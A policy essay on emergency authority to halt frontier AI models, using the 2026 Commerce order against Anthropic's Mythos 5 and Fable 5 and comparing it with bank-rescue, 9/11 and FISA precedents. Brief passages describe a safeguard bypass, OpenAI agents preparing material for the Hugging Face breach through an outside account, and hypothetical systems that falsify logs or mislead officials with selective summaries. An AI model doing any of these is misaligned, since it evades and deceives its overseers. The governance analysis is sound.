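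On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

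### Whose decision was it?

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licenses, but he said this kind of letter does not need their formal sign-off (S&P Global, 2026).

In practice many people took part. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes a Friday morning meeting that included Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. About half a dozen senior officials, including Lutnick, then spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over three calls. Someone also asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, for its view of Amazon's findings.

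Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). After realizing that the letter would force the models offline, Amodei called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

The June halt was therefore legally one official's decision, though there was a good deal of informal consultation around it. But everyone consulted inside the government worked for the president, and none of the published accounts mentions an official who argued against the order. The consultation also began with Bessent, who was the contact for Amazon's warning even though, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes, he does not directly oversee AI testing. The government's specialists are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of Lutnick's department.

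Kessler denied that a phone call had decided the matter. He told the committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such evaluations. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The press accounts of June 12 mention a check by the NSA but do not make clear what CAISI had tested before the letter went out.

Some officials may also have had reasons that Amazon's warning did not cover. The NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to an approved list of Mythos users, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026)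 cites a source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If this was part of the reason, even a complete fix for the reported flaw would not have removed the government's worry.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, gave the fullest public defense of the order. In posts that Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and Rozenshtein describe, he presented the order as a reluctant response to a company that would not deal with a serious problem. Anthropic said it was complying but called the order a misunderstanding.

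| Disputed point | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It could make the model work as a cyber weapon | It was narrow and exposed only minor, previously known software flaws |
| Were rival models as dangerous? | No, because none had reached the level of Mythos | Less capable models could find the same flaws |
| Did Anthropic have a choice? | Officials begged it for hours to cooperate | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
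| How did Amodei respond? | He refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | He had seen no evidence that justified a recall |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes and asked for more | CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong |

The accounts of the calls conflict less than they first appear to. Officials told Politico that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to pull the model. An official who believed the danger was urgent would see that as a refusal, while a chief executive who had heard only a verbal description of the evidence would see it as a reasonable request. White House officials were also baffled that Amodei had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb yet would not take the model down over a known weakness.

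On the technical question, the public evidence supports Anthropic, partly because the government has published none. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including several much weaker ones, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. These were the company's own tests, but outside specialists had reached similar views. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with it. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other companies' leading models had the same problem.

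The government could still have reasonably worried that someone who got past one safeguard on an unusually capable model might soon get past another, and might then get the model to do something weaker models cannot. But that would have been a reason to worry about the whole class of model before June 9, when officials could have objected to the release and did not.

### Quick to impose, slower to lift

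The order shows that the government can act fast. Both models were offline a little over a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent and less than five hours after the letter arrived. If attackers had been about to use the flaw against banks, that speed might have prevented a lot of damage.

It is less clear that sole authority was the reason for the speed. The senior officials whose agreement a stricter law might have required had already met that morning, and much of the afternoon was spent trying to persuade Anthropic. Asking two of those officials to sign the letter might have added only minutes. The department saved more time by skipping a formal interagency review.

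Lifting the restrictions took far longer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, and one source described scores of meetings involving far more agencies than a single technical problem normally would. Agency heads then approved the changes one by one, according to Axios. One letter had started the halt, but ending it required satisfying several officials. This arrangement makes unneeded halts last longer, because each additional person can prolong the halt by asking for one more fix. Within days of the order, Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat, in an interview reported in The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, but Fable 5 stayed off until the end of the month.

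### An order without reasons

Lutnick's letter cited national security but gave no specifics about the concern, according to Anthropic. The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. Some secrecy was justified because a public description of the flaw could have helped attackers. But officials could have given the company a confidential explanation and the public a general one.

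Six days after the order, four House members sent Lutnick a dozen questions. Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, would introduce their rival bills five weeks later. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), the members asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Remarkably, the halt was already under way and they still had to ask who in the administration would decide whether access could be restored.

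The missing reasons also mattered in practice, because a company that doesn't know what the government objects to can't tell when it has fixed the problem, and the official who gave the order can change the requirements without anyone noticing. An official who decides alone doesn't have to explain the decision to a colleague before acting, so a legal duty to write down the reasons matters more than it would for a group.

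### Was the response proportionate?

The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including citizens of close allies and Anthropic's foreign employees. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no suitable middle course. In his view, a narrow bypass might call for a software fix and closer monitoring, and a more serious one might call for restricted access. He blames the lack of a trusted process for checking claims about a bypass, and says his argument holds even if the government was right about the danger.

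The remedy was fairly modest. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It could presumably have kept the models running while it built the filter, though this would have left the flaw unfixed for about two weeks. Whether that risk was worth taking depends on how bad the flaw was, and the two sides never settled that in public.

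### Retaliation and favoritism

The administration had already been fighting Anthropic for months. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. No American business had received that designation before. In late August a federal judge in California found it to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In the opening of its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record for the government's justification "slim."

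The Pentagon won a parallel case about a separate designation under another statute. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled in September that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Neither case concerned the June order.

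Some evidence suggests that the old feud influenced the halt. Officials restricted only Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials choose favorites for personal and political reasons. Sacks insisted that the earlier disputes had nothing to do with it. The warning also came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, both of which count against the retaliation theory. But the administration only made a request of OpenAI, whereas its order to Anthropic carried penalties.

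The available evidence on the halt does not prove retaliation, but it shows how hard retaliation is to rule out when one department can act privately against one company. In September Lutnick told an interviewer that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The remark, in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), may have referred only to safety fixes. But it could also mean that a company keeps its models running by staying in favor, and other companies have good reason to read it that way. One person familiar with the June order predicted that companies would not dare to cross the White House.

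Favoritism could also work through the people who supply the evidence. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Rasser objects to a system in which the result may depend on which chief executive has a particular secretary's phone number. This risk is greater when one official decides alone, because a company needs to win over only one office to get a rival's product switched off.

### Why the courts had little to say

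Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks Anthropic's cooperation may have worked better than a lawsuit, and suggests that other companies consider the same approach. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Anthropic therefore had good reasons not to test whether the order was legal, even though it had the most at stake.

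One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it filed a complaint in Washington asking a judge to strike the order down, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential." The company argued that the order went beyond every law that could support it, and that Congress would have to authorize such a power clearly.

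Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. A full court decision usually takes much longer. The California judgment against the Pentagon, for example, came nearly six months after the designation. An official who orders short halts may therefore face little judicial review, even if some of the orders are unlawful. A small customer could also go out of business before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

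### What one company's halt cannot show

The June order left customers plenty of alternatives, so it does not show how much damage a nationwide halt would do. Anthropic also obeyed the same evening, but nobody knows how quickly several companies would comply if they were all ordered to halt, especially if one went to court first.

Officials feared misuse by people, and nobody suggested that a model was resisting its developer or copying itself elsewhere. Engineers could study the problem calmly once access had stopped. An official facing an escaped system might have worse evidence and less time.

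A nationwide halt would probably carry less risk of favoritism, because it would hurt the administration's friends as well as its critics. For the same reason, an official would face much more pressure not to order one.

### The power to refuse

If only one official may order a halt, that official can also prevent one by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary's refusal would be final unless the president intervened. Current law spreads the power across departments, but the president can overrule them.

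A president already has political reasons to refuse a halt. In the weeks before the June order, Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary reporting system for new AI models, because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) adds that the version he eventually issued explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. A nationwide halt would threaten that lead far more than voluntary reporting would. But the same administration halted two leading models soon afterward, so its general attitude to regulation was a poor predictor of what it would do in an emergency.

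Commercial pressure would also discourage a halt. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explains that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. Halting every frontier model could hurt investors, suppliers and many businesses that use AI, and voters might blame the president. The commerce secretary would be an awkward choice to weigh this harm against public safety, because part of the job is to promote American industry.

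The armed forces have an interest too. A presidential memorandum issued in June directs national security agencies to make sure that companies cannot, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable AI systems that the agencies' missions depend on. The memorandum is aimed at vendors and does not forbid the government from ordering a halt. But an official who wanted to halt such a system during a war would surely hear strong objections from the Pentagon. Some of those objections might be right, since a halt could endanger troops.

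Kessler's office restricted Anthropic within a day, but it has been accused of inaction on other security questions. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why it had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen sent nine months earlier, which identified high-risk industries such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. The office had also added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS finding reported by S&P Global. Diplomacy may explain the inaction, and neither case involved halting AI.

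An official's refusal to order a halt is harder to challenge than a halt order. Anthropic and its customers knew at once that the government had acted against them, but people endangered by a refusal might never learn that anyone had considered a halt. The Supreme Court has also presumed since 1985 that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Congress can override that presumption, but a law saying only that an official "may" order a halt would probably not be enough.

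An official who sometimes refused to order a halt for political or commercial reasons would miss many more real emergencies. In the earlier arithmetic, one official missed 20% of them through honest mistakes. If the official also had a one-in-four chance of refusing whatever the evidence, the share missed would rise to 40% (1 − 0.75 × 0.8).

A refusal would do less harm if the developer shut the model down itself, as most probably would if the danger were obvious.

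### Absence and incapacity

The person with the power to halt AI could be on a plane, in surgery or asleep. On June 12, a workday, Bessent had to join the first meeting remotely because he was traveling to Houston. Officials said they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called that completely false, and a person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. Even a 75-minute delay could matter if a model were spreading.

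Ordinary absence is the easiest of these problems to solve, because a deputy can take over. Federal law generally lets the senior deputy act for a cabinet secretary who dies, resigns or becomes unable to do the job. This arrangement works less well when nobody knows that the secretary is unable to work. In January 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spent three days in the hospital before the White House found out, although his deputy had taken over some of his duties.

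Impaired judgment is harder to deal with than absence. An official who is exhausted, drunk or in the early stages of dementia may go on answering the phone and giving orders, as the worries about Richard Nixon in 1974 illustrate. Colleagues may notice but hesitate to say so. A cabinet secretary is a safer choice than the president in this respect, because the president can replace a secretary immediately. Taking power from an unwilling president under the Twenty-fifth Amendment requires the vice president and a majority of the cabinet, who would be unlikely to manage it during a fast emergency.

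An unconscious president cannot order a nuclear first strike, but if the only official who can halt AI is unconscious, the system keeps running.

### Deceiving the decision-maker

Someone could trick a lone official into ordering an unnecessary halt. The June order began with telephone calls about a private company's test results. Those calls were genuine, but similar ones could be forged. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable. A foreign government or an unscrupulous competitor could fake a warning from a chief executive and support it with invented test results and computer logs.

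The opposite deception would keep a dangerous system running. A developer might play down an incident to protect its share price, or a system that had escaped control might falsify its own records, as in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues. Officials could also mislead themselves by relying on AI to summarize the evidence. Suppose a secretary's staff had an hour to examine 10,000 pages of logs and asked a chatbot for a summary. If the chatbot ran on the model under suspicion or a closely related one, it might mislead them without inventing anything, by leaving out the one entry that mattered.

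Persuasion might work on an official even where forged evidence would fail. An AI system, or a person using one, could study the official's speeches and past decisions and tailor arguments to that official's fears, such as losing to China or crashing the stock market. This is easier to do to one known person than to several people with different concerns. The danger is still hypothetical for AI halts, though lobbyists have long used a slower version of the method.

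The most direct protection is to have someone outside the official's own staff check the evidence. The NSA apparently did this in June, although the government has never published what the NSA found. The agency doing the check does not need a veto. But the check helps only if the official waits for the result, and the law behind the June order did not require Lutnick to wait.

### Accountability, dismissal, courts and succession

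Supporters of sole authority can reply that it makes responsibility clear. This was partly true in June, because Lutnick's name was on the letter and lawmakers knew whom to question. About a month after the order, Kessler was answering critics from both parties. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models.

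But if Trump told Lutnick to send the letter, the official who signed the order didn't make the decision, and responsibility was less clear than it looked. Public questioning also came too late to help anyone who had lost access to the models, since Commerce had already lifted the order.

The president can dismiss a secretary who abuses the power or fails to use it, and can act much faster than a court. This is a safeguard if the president disagrees with the secretary, but it would not have helped in June, when the president reportedly wanted the halt. The threat of dismissal might also discourage a secretary from ordering a halt the president would dislike, even if the evidence for it were strong.

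Courts are a much stronger check on an official who halts AI without good reason than on one who refuses to act, although the two Pentagon cases suggest that courts can differ over how far to trust a claim of national security. Congress could strengthen the check on refusals by requiring the official to decide within a fixed time after a serious warning and to record the reasons, so that a judge or a committee would at least have a record to examine.

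Succession rules cover death, illness and some absences, if someone recognizes the problem and the deputy has the same access to evidence. They would not help if the secretary were healthy and present but unwilling to act, because a deputy takes over only when the secretary cannot serve.

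## What are the dangers of requiring several officials to agree?

Requiring a second official's agreement would not help if the first one refused to halt a dangerous AI system, because the second could block a halt but not order one. The officials may also take too long, disagree, be out of reach or each leave the decision to someone else. If the same president can dismiss all of them, they may sign whatever the president wants, and the extra signatures then add delay without much of a check.

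### A joint decision in one weekend

In March 2023 customers rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank, and California's banking regulator closed it on Friday, March 10. Most of the bank's deposits were uninsured because federal insurance normally stops at $250,000. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually has to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which would probably have left large depositors with losses. Many of them were companies that had to pay their staff the following week.

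The law allows an exception, but many officials have to agree to it. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception in writing. The treasury secretary then decides after consulting the president, whose agreement is not legally required. The exception therefore needed the votes of at least four of the five FDIC directors and at least four Federal Reserve governors, as well as the approval of the secretary, Janet Yellen.

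Reuters' *Tech pressure, Yellen everywhere* (2023) gives the timetable. Officials closed the bank by about noon Eastern time on Friday. On Saturday, as a second bank, Signature, ran into similar trouble, Yellen and the heads of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve agreed to use the exception. Both boards voted unanimously on Sunday. Soon after 6 p.m. that day, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that depositors at both banks would have access to all their money. The announcement came about 53 hours after the first bank closed, allowing for the clock change that Sunday.

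The voting itself probably took little of that time. The FDIC spent much of the weekend trying to sell Silicon Valley Bank, and two possible buyers backed away. White House staff drafted announcements for several outcomes because they did not know until shortly before 6 p.m. whether a sale might still happen. Officials also had to finish before Asian markets opened at around 6 p.m., and they used nearly all the time they had. So three institutions can agree on something expensive within about two days, but nobody knows whether they could have done it in two hours.

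The decision seems to have been a good one. GAO found that it likely helped prevent further instability, but the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending program the same evening, and nobody can separate the two effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the FDIC's estimated loss from protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion.

But a weekend would not slow an AI emergency as it slowed the banking crisis. Closing the bank stopped withdrawals there, and most markets were shut until Sunday evening, so the damage grew slowly while officials talked. A model that was copying itself would keep doing so throughout the weekend. If each hour carried a 5% risk of losing the ability to stop it, as assumed earlier, officials who took 53 hours would have only about a 7% chance of still being able to stop it.

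### Two decisions on September 11

On the morning of September 11, 2001, managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped civil aviation across the United States without waiting for their superiors' approval. Two hijacked airliners had hit the World Trade Center by 9:03. A manager at the FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, then asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop all takeoffs nationwide. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* records that the Command Center gave the order at 9:25, while executives at headquarters were still discussing it.

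At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the center's national operations manager, was on his first day in the job. He ordered all aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 did so without incident. The 9/11 Commission attributes the order to Sliney, though some accounts credit Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta.

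Sliney told a 9/11 Commission hearing (2004) that he based the landing order on advice from the supervisors and specialists around him. He believed he had the authority to give it, and Monte Belger, who had been the FAA's acting deputy administrator, agreed. So an official well below the top of the agency used sole authority to ground the planes, after consulting colleagues informally.

The same agency handled another decision that morning differently. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked aircraft. The Command Center replied that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, the Command Center raised the question with headquarters, and the person who answered said that "everybody just left the room." The aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers fought back.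 Headquarters never asked for fighters, and the military's air defenders first heard about the flight at 10:07.

A quicker request might not have changed the outcome, since shortly after 10:10 the fighters over Washington still had no clearance to shoot. Acting fast also led to mistakes. The military launched fighters from Virginia to look for American 11 after a report that it was heading for Washington, though the plane had already hit the World Trade Center. Still, the contrast is strong evidence that an emergency decision can be made faster if someone on duty has the authority to make it.

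The grounding is probably the closest American precedent for a nationwide AI halt, because it covered every airline at once. But it had advantages that an AI halt would lack. Managers routinely stopped takeoffs at particular airports, and had already done so across much of the East Coast that morning. Sliney called the national order "a natural extension" of those smaller ones. Pilots also knew how to land, and their aircraft would have had to land within hours anyway.

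### How fast would an AI emergency move?

The June halt of Anthropic's models was more like the bank rescue. Officials spent about a day on it and had time for meetings and calls, and nobody has shown that the danger grew in the meantime. A model spreading from one computer to another would be more like the hijackings, although it would be much harder to track than an aircraft on radar.

OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the July breach of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later established that its agents had used an outside account to prepare and store material for the attack from July 9 to 13. An alert from the company's monitoring led to the discovery on July 19. OpenAI stopped the test soon afterward but took until July 23 to shut down the work known to involve that family of models. It found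 and shut down one more version on July 29.

Even a slow committee would have made little difference in July, because nobody knew for at least ten days that there was a decision to make. Three officials who needed six hours to agree would have added only slightly to the total delay, so better detection would have helped far more than a faster decision.

That may change as companies get faster. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers. On September 2 it told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that it was building automated shutdown tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats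 it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

If companies can meet these limits, a government panel that needed an afternoon could become the slowest part of the response. Most of the time, the company would already have paused its own model. The panel would matter mainly if a company refused to act or had lost control, or if several companies' models shared the same flaw. The 30-minute target is for pausing a company's internal work, which mainly inconveniences its own researchers. Officials deciding whether to switch off models that hospitals use might reasonably want longer.

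OpenAI's rule requires staff to pause the activity if they are unsure, and this default matters more than the length of the deadline. When officials must agree on a halt, the system keeps running while they are unsure. A government could adopt OpenAI's default without using the same deadline.

### Deadlock

Officials may disagree even when they have enough time. The FDIC's board was unanimous in March 2023 but split 3 to 2 that November over a special charge on banks to recover the cost of the rescue, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Special Assessment for March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The charge needed only a simple majority, but the rescue needed two-thirds, so the same split in March would have blocked it. The November dispute was about who should pay, however, and directors can disagree about that in a calm period more easily than about whether to stop a bank run.

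Deadlock seems more likely over AI, partly because officials have no settled test to apply. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of a system should trigger an emergency response. Two careful officials could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether there was an emergency. Their departments' interests could also divide them. A defense secretary might agree to a halt only if military systems stayed on, and a commerce secretary might hold out for exemptions for exporters.

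Most of the officials might also agree that something must stop but disagree on how much. Suppose one official wants to halt every frontier model, another wants to halt only the model that caused the incident, and a third wants no halt. If each official votes only for a first choice, no proposal has a majority. But if they vote first on halting the single model, two of them should support it. A law could require officials to start with the narrowest halt that might work, and then decide separately whether to extend it.

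Reformers can accept deadlock over nuclear first use because it means no strike. An AI law could reverse the default, so that a tie produced a halt. With two officials, however, the law would no longer require agreement, since either could cause a halt alone. A majority vote of three avoids ties without giving any one person that power. Written criteria would also help, as they did in 2023, when officials had to decide whether treating the banks in the ordinary way would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Such criteria leave room for judgment, but they get everyone to answer the same question.

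### A member who cannot be reached

In 2023 the officials who had to agree had a day's warning and mostly stayed near their phones. Even so, Yellen spent three hours of that Friday testifying to Congress. Someone could have pulled her out of the hearing, but an official on a long flight or under anesthetic would have been harder to reach.

On September 11, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld went to the Pentagon parking lot to help with the rescue after the building was hit. The Pentagon had started a conference call at 9:29 and asked the FAA for an update, but got no answer because nobody had added the agency to the call. If a decision had required both Rumsfeld and the FAA to agree, either absence would have stopped it, even though neither had refused.

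The risk that someone won't answer in time grows quickly with the number of officials who must agree. If each of three officials has a 90% chance of answering within half an hour, and their absences are unrelated, all three will answer only about 73% of the time. At least two will answer about 97% of the time. If each official had one equally reachable deputy, the chance of an answer from all three pairs would also be about 97%.

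The danger that officials can't be reached is fairly easy to reduce with a duty roster, deputies with full authority, and a rule that only some members must agree. These measures work less well if the emergency disrupts communications, because the same failure could make everyone unreachable. Deputies also need to have seen the evidence and practiced the procedure beforehand. Otherwise, they may be reachable but unwilling to approve a halt.

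### When nobody thinks the decision is theirs

When several officials share a decision, each may expect another to make it. Each may think that a colleague has better information, or prefer that a colleague take the blame. A panel member who fails to act can also say that nobody called a vote, an excuse that an official deciding alone would not have.

The FAA had this problem on September 11, 2001. Its rules made a "hijack coordinator" at headquarters responsible for requesting military help, but the Commission's staff later had difficulty finding two witnesses who named the same person as that day's coordinator. Belger said he had assumed that the military's command center was listening to the FAA's shared line, because it always had been in his 30 years at the agency, but the officer there was monitoring it only occasionally. Commissioner John Lehman called FAA headquarters a "black hole"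 for decisions that others sent up to it.

Information can also get lost when officials divide up the work. At about 9:16, controllers in Boston asked the Command Center to warn aircraft nationwide to secure their cockpits. Sliney had handed his desk and telephone to a colleague so he could concentrate on operations, and he testified that the request never reached him. The Commission found no evidence that managers told other centers to issue the warning. Hijackers took over United 93 about 12 minutes after Boston's request.

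Nearly three years later, Sliney still did not know how much authority he had. He told the Commission about an unidentified aircraft that had recently approached New York at 300 knots. When the air defense command asked whether he was requesting fighters, he wasn't sure he was allowed to. Officials discussed the value of collaborating before confirming that he could make the request himself if there was no time to collaborate. By then the aircraft, which turned out to be on a civilian photography flight, had already passed Manhattan.

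The 2023 bank decision involved far more people, but responsibility was clearer. Each board had to vote and put its recommendation in writing, and Yellen had to make the final determination. The law also required her to notify Congress and keep the documents for GAO, which must review every use of the exception. An AI law could make responsibility similarly clear by naming one official who must call a vote after a serious warning, giving the others a deadline, and recording each official's vote or failure to answer. Officials might still be timid, but they would find it harder to wait for one another to act.

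### Several signatures from one administration

As with the nuclear proposals, a president who wanted a halt could replace any official who refused to sign. Blocking a halt would be easier, because the president would need only one loyal official to withhold agreement.

The bank case was different because, by law, a president can remove a Federal Reserve governor only for cause, and no party may hold more than three of the five seats on the FDIC's board. Under a Democratic president, both Republican directors voted for the rescue in March 2023 and against the special charge in November. The November vote shows that they were willing to dissent, which makes their earlier agreement more meaningful.

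Requiring subordinates to sign has some value. A secretary who has to sign may ask a question that nobody else asked, insist on seeing the evidence, or resign publicly. The written record might also help a judge later decide whether the reasons for the halt were genuine. But if the purpose is to prevent a president from using a halt to punish a company, at least one of the people who must agree should be someone the president cannot fire.

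An independent official with a veto could stop a politically motivated halt, but would also increase the risk of a necessary one being blocked, because the president would have no quick way to overrule a refusal. For a halt, independence is an advantage only if the official understands the danger and can be reached in time, though supporters of concurrence sometimes treat it as having no drawbacks.

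### Who could the second person be?

There seems to be no published comparison of the candidates for this role, so the ratings below are judgments rather than findings.

| Possible second party | Independence from the president | Expertise in AI | Availability at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another cabinet secretary | Low | Usually low, but with access to staff | High, with a deputy as backup |
| Head of a technical agency | Low, unless Congress protects the post | High | High if the agency keeps someone on duty |
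| Congressional leaders | High for the opposition, lower for the president's party | Low | Uncertain, especially when Congress is away |
| Federal judge | High | Low without independent advisers | High if the court keeps a judge on duty |

Another cabinet secretary would be the easiest official to add, because cabinet secretaries have secure telephones, security clearances and deputies, and are used to being called at night. But a second secretary would add little independence and might also have a conflicting interest.

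The head of a technical agency would be better at spotting a false alarm. The obvious candidates are the directors of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Each would be a weak check on the secretary they report to, so pairing the homeland security secretary with the center's director, who works in the Commerce Department, would be a modest improvement. Congress could go further and protect the director from dismissal, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A board like the Federal Reserve's might have a better chance in court, but there would be more people to reach.

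Congressional leaders have a weaker claim to a say in halting AI than in nuclear first use, because the power to declare war does not apply. A halt under an existing statute would be ordinary law enforcement, and under the 1983 ruling against congressional vetoes, a few leaders probably could not lawfully block it. Requiring their consent would also bring party politics into a technical judgment, and one party might ask for something in return. The leaders could still be notified and give advice.

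A judge is the most independent of the four and can often be reached quickly. Federal magistrate judges already approve urgent search warrants by telephone, sometimes in the middle of the night. A judge is well placed to ask whether the law allows the order and whether officials have singled out one company unfairly. A judge would find the technical evidence harder to assess, but a court could keep a few advisers with security clearances on call.

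The best choice depends on which mistake Congress most wants to prevent. If it is most worried about officials misreading a technical warning, the head of a technical agency would probably add the most. If it is most worried about another order that looks like retaliation, a judge would be better. Requiring both would guard against more kinds of error, but the official who wanted the halt would then have to reach two people and get both to agree. That might be acceptable before a planned nationwide halt, but it would be risky if a model was already spreading.

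## Can one official act first and others confirm afterwards?

A halt can take effect immediately and still require a second opinion. Under ratification, one official stops the AI system, and the order lapses unless others approve it by a deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such deadline.

A ratification law for AI might work like this:

1. One named official signs an order that takes effect immediately, covers specific systems and expires after, say, 72 hours.
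2. Within a few hours, the official sends written reasons and the evidence to a second body, such as a judge or a three-member board. The company gets as much of this as is safe to share.
3. The second body hears from the company and from technical advisers who don't work for the official.
4. Before the deadline, the second body can approve the halt for a further fixed period, narrow it or reject it.
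5. If it rejects the order or does nothing, the company may switch the system back on.

Confirmation afterwards suits an AI halt because officials can undo most of the halt's effects. It would be useless for a nuclear launch, since the missiles would reach their targets in about half an hour, long before anyone finished a review. Congress could at most prevent further strikes. Nuclear reformers therefore have to require a second person's agreement before the order is given, while an AI law can let others confirm a halt after it begins.

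We can roughly estimate the effect of ratification from the earlier example with three officials. One official orders a halt in 10% of false alarms. If two of the three members of an independent panel must then approve the order, only about 0.3% of false alarms lead to a lasting halt (0.1 × 0.028). In real emergencies, the official orders a halt 80% of the time. The panel upholds the halt in about 72% of emergencies (0.8 × 0.896) and wrongly ends it in about 8%. Ratification therefore shortens nearly all unneeded halts, but it doesn't help when the official fails to act. The panel might do better than these figures because it would have days to decide, or worse if it saw only the official's evidence.

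### Surveillance before a judge approves

The United States uses ratification for some emergency surveillance. The government normally needs a judge's order before it can conduct electronic surveillance inside the country to gather foreign intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* allows the attorney general to authorize the surveillance immediately if there is no time to get an order and the facts would justify one. The attorney general must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, a judge refuses the application or the seven days run out, whichever comes first.

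If no judge approves, the government cannot use the information as evidence in any court or other official proceeding. This gives the attorney general little reason to start surveillance that a judge would reject. An AI halt produces no evidence to exclude, so a law would need some other penalty for a bad order. It could require the government to publish its reasons, for example, or to compensate the company and its customers. But taxpayers would fund the compensation, and the prospect of a large bill might make an official hesitate in a real emergency.

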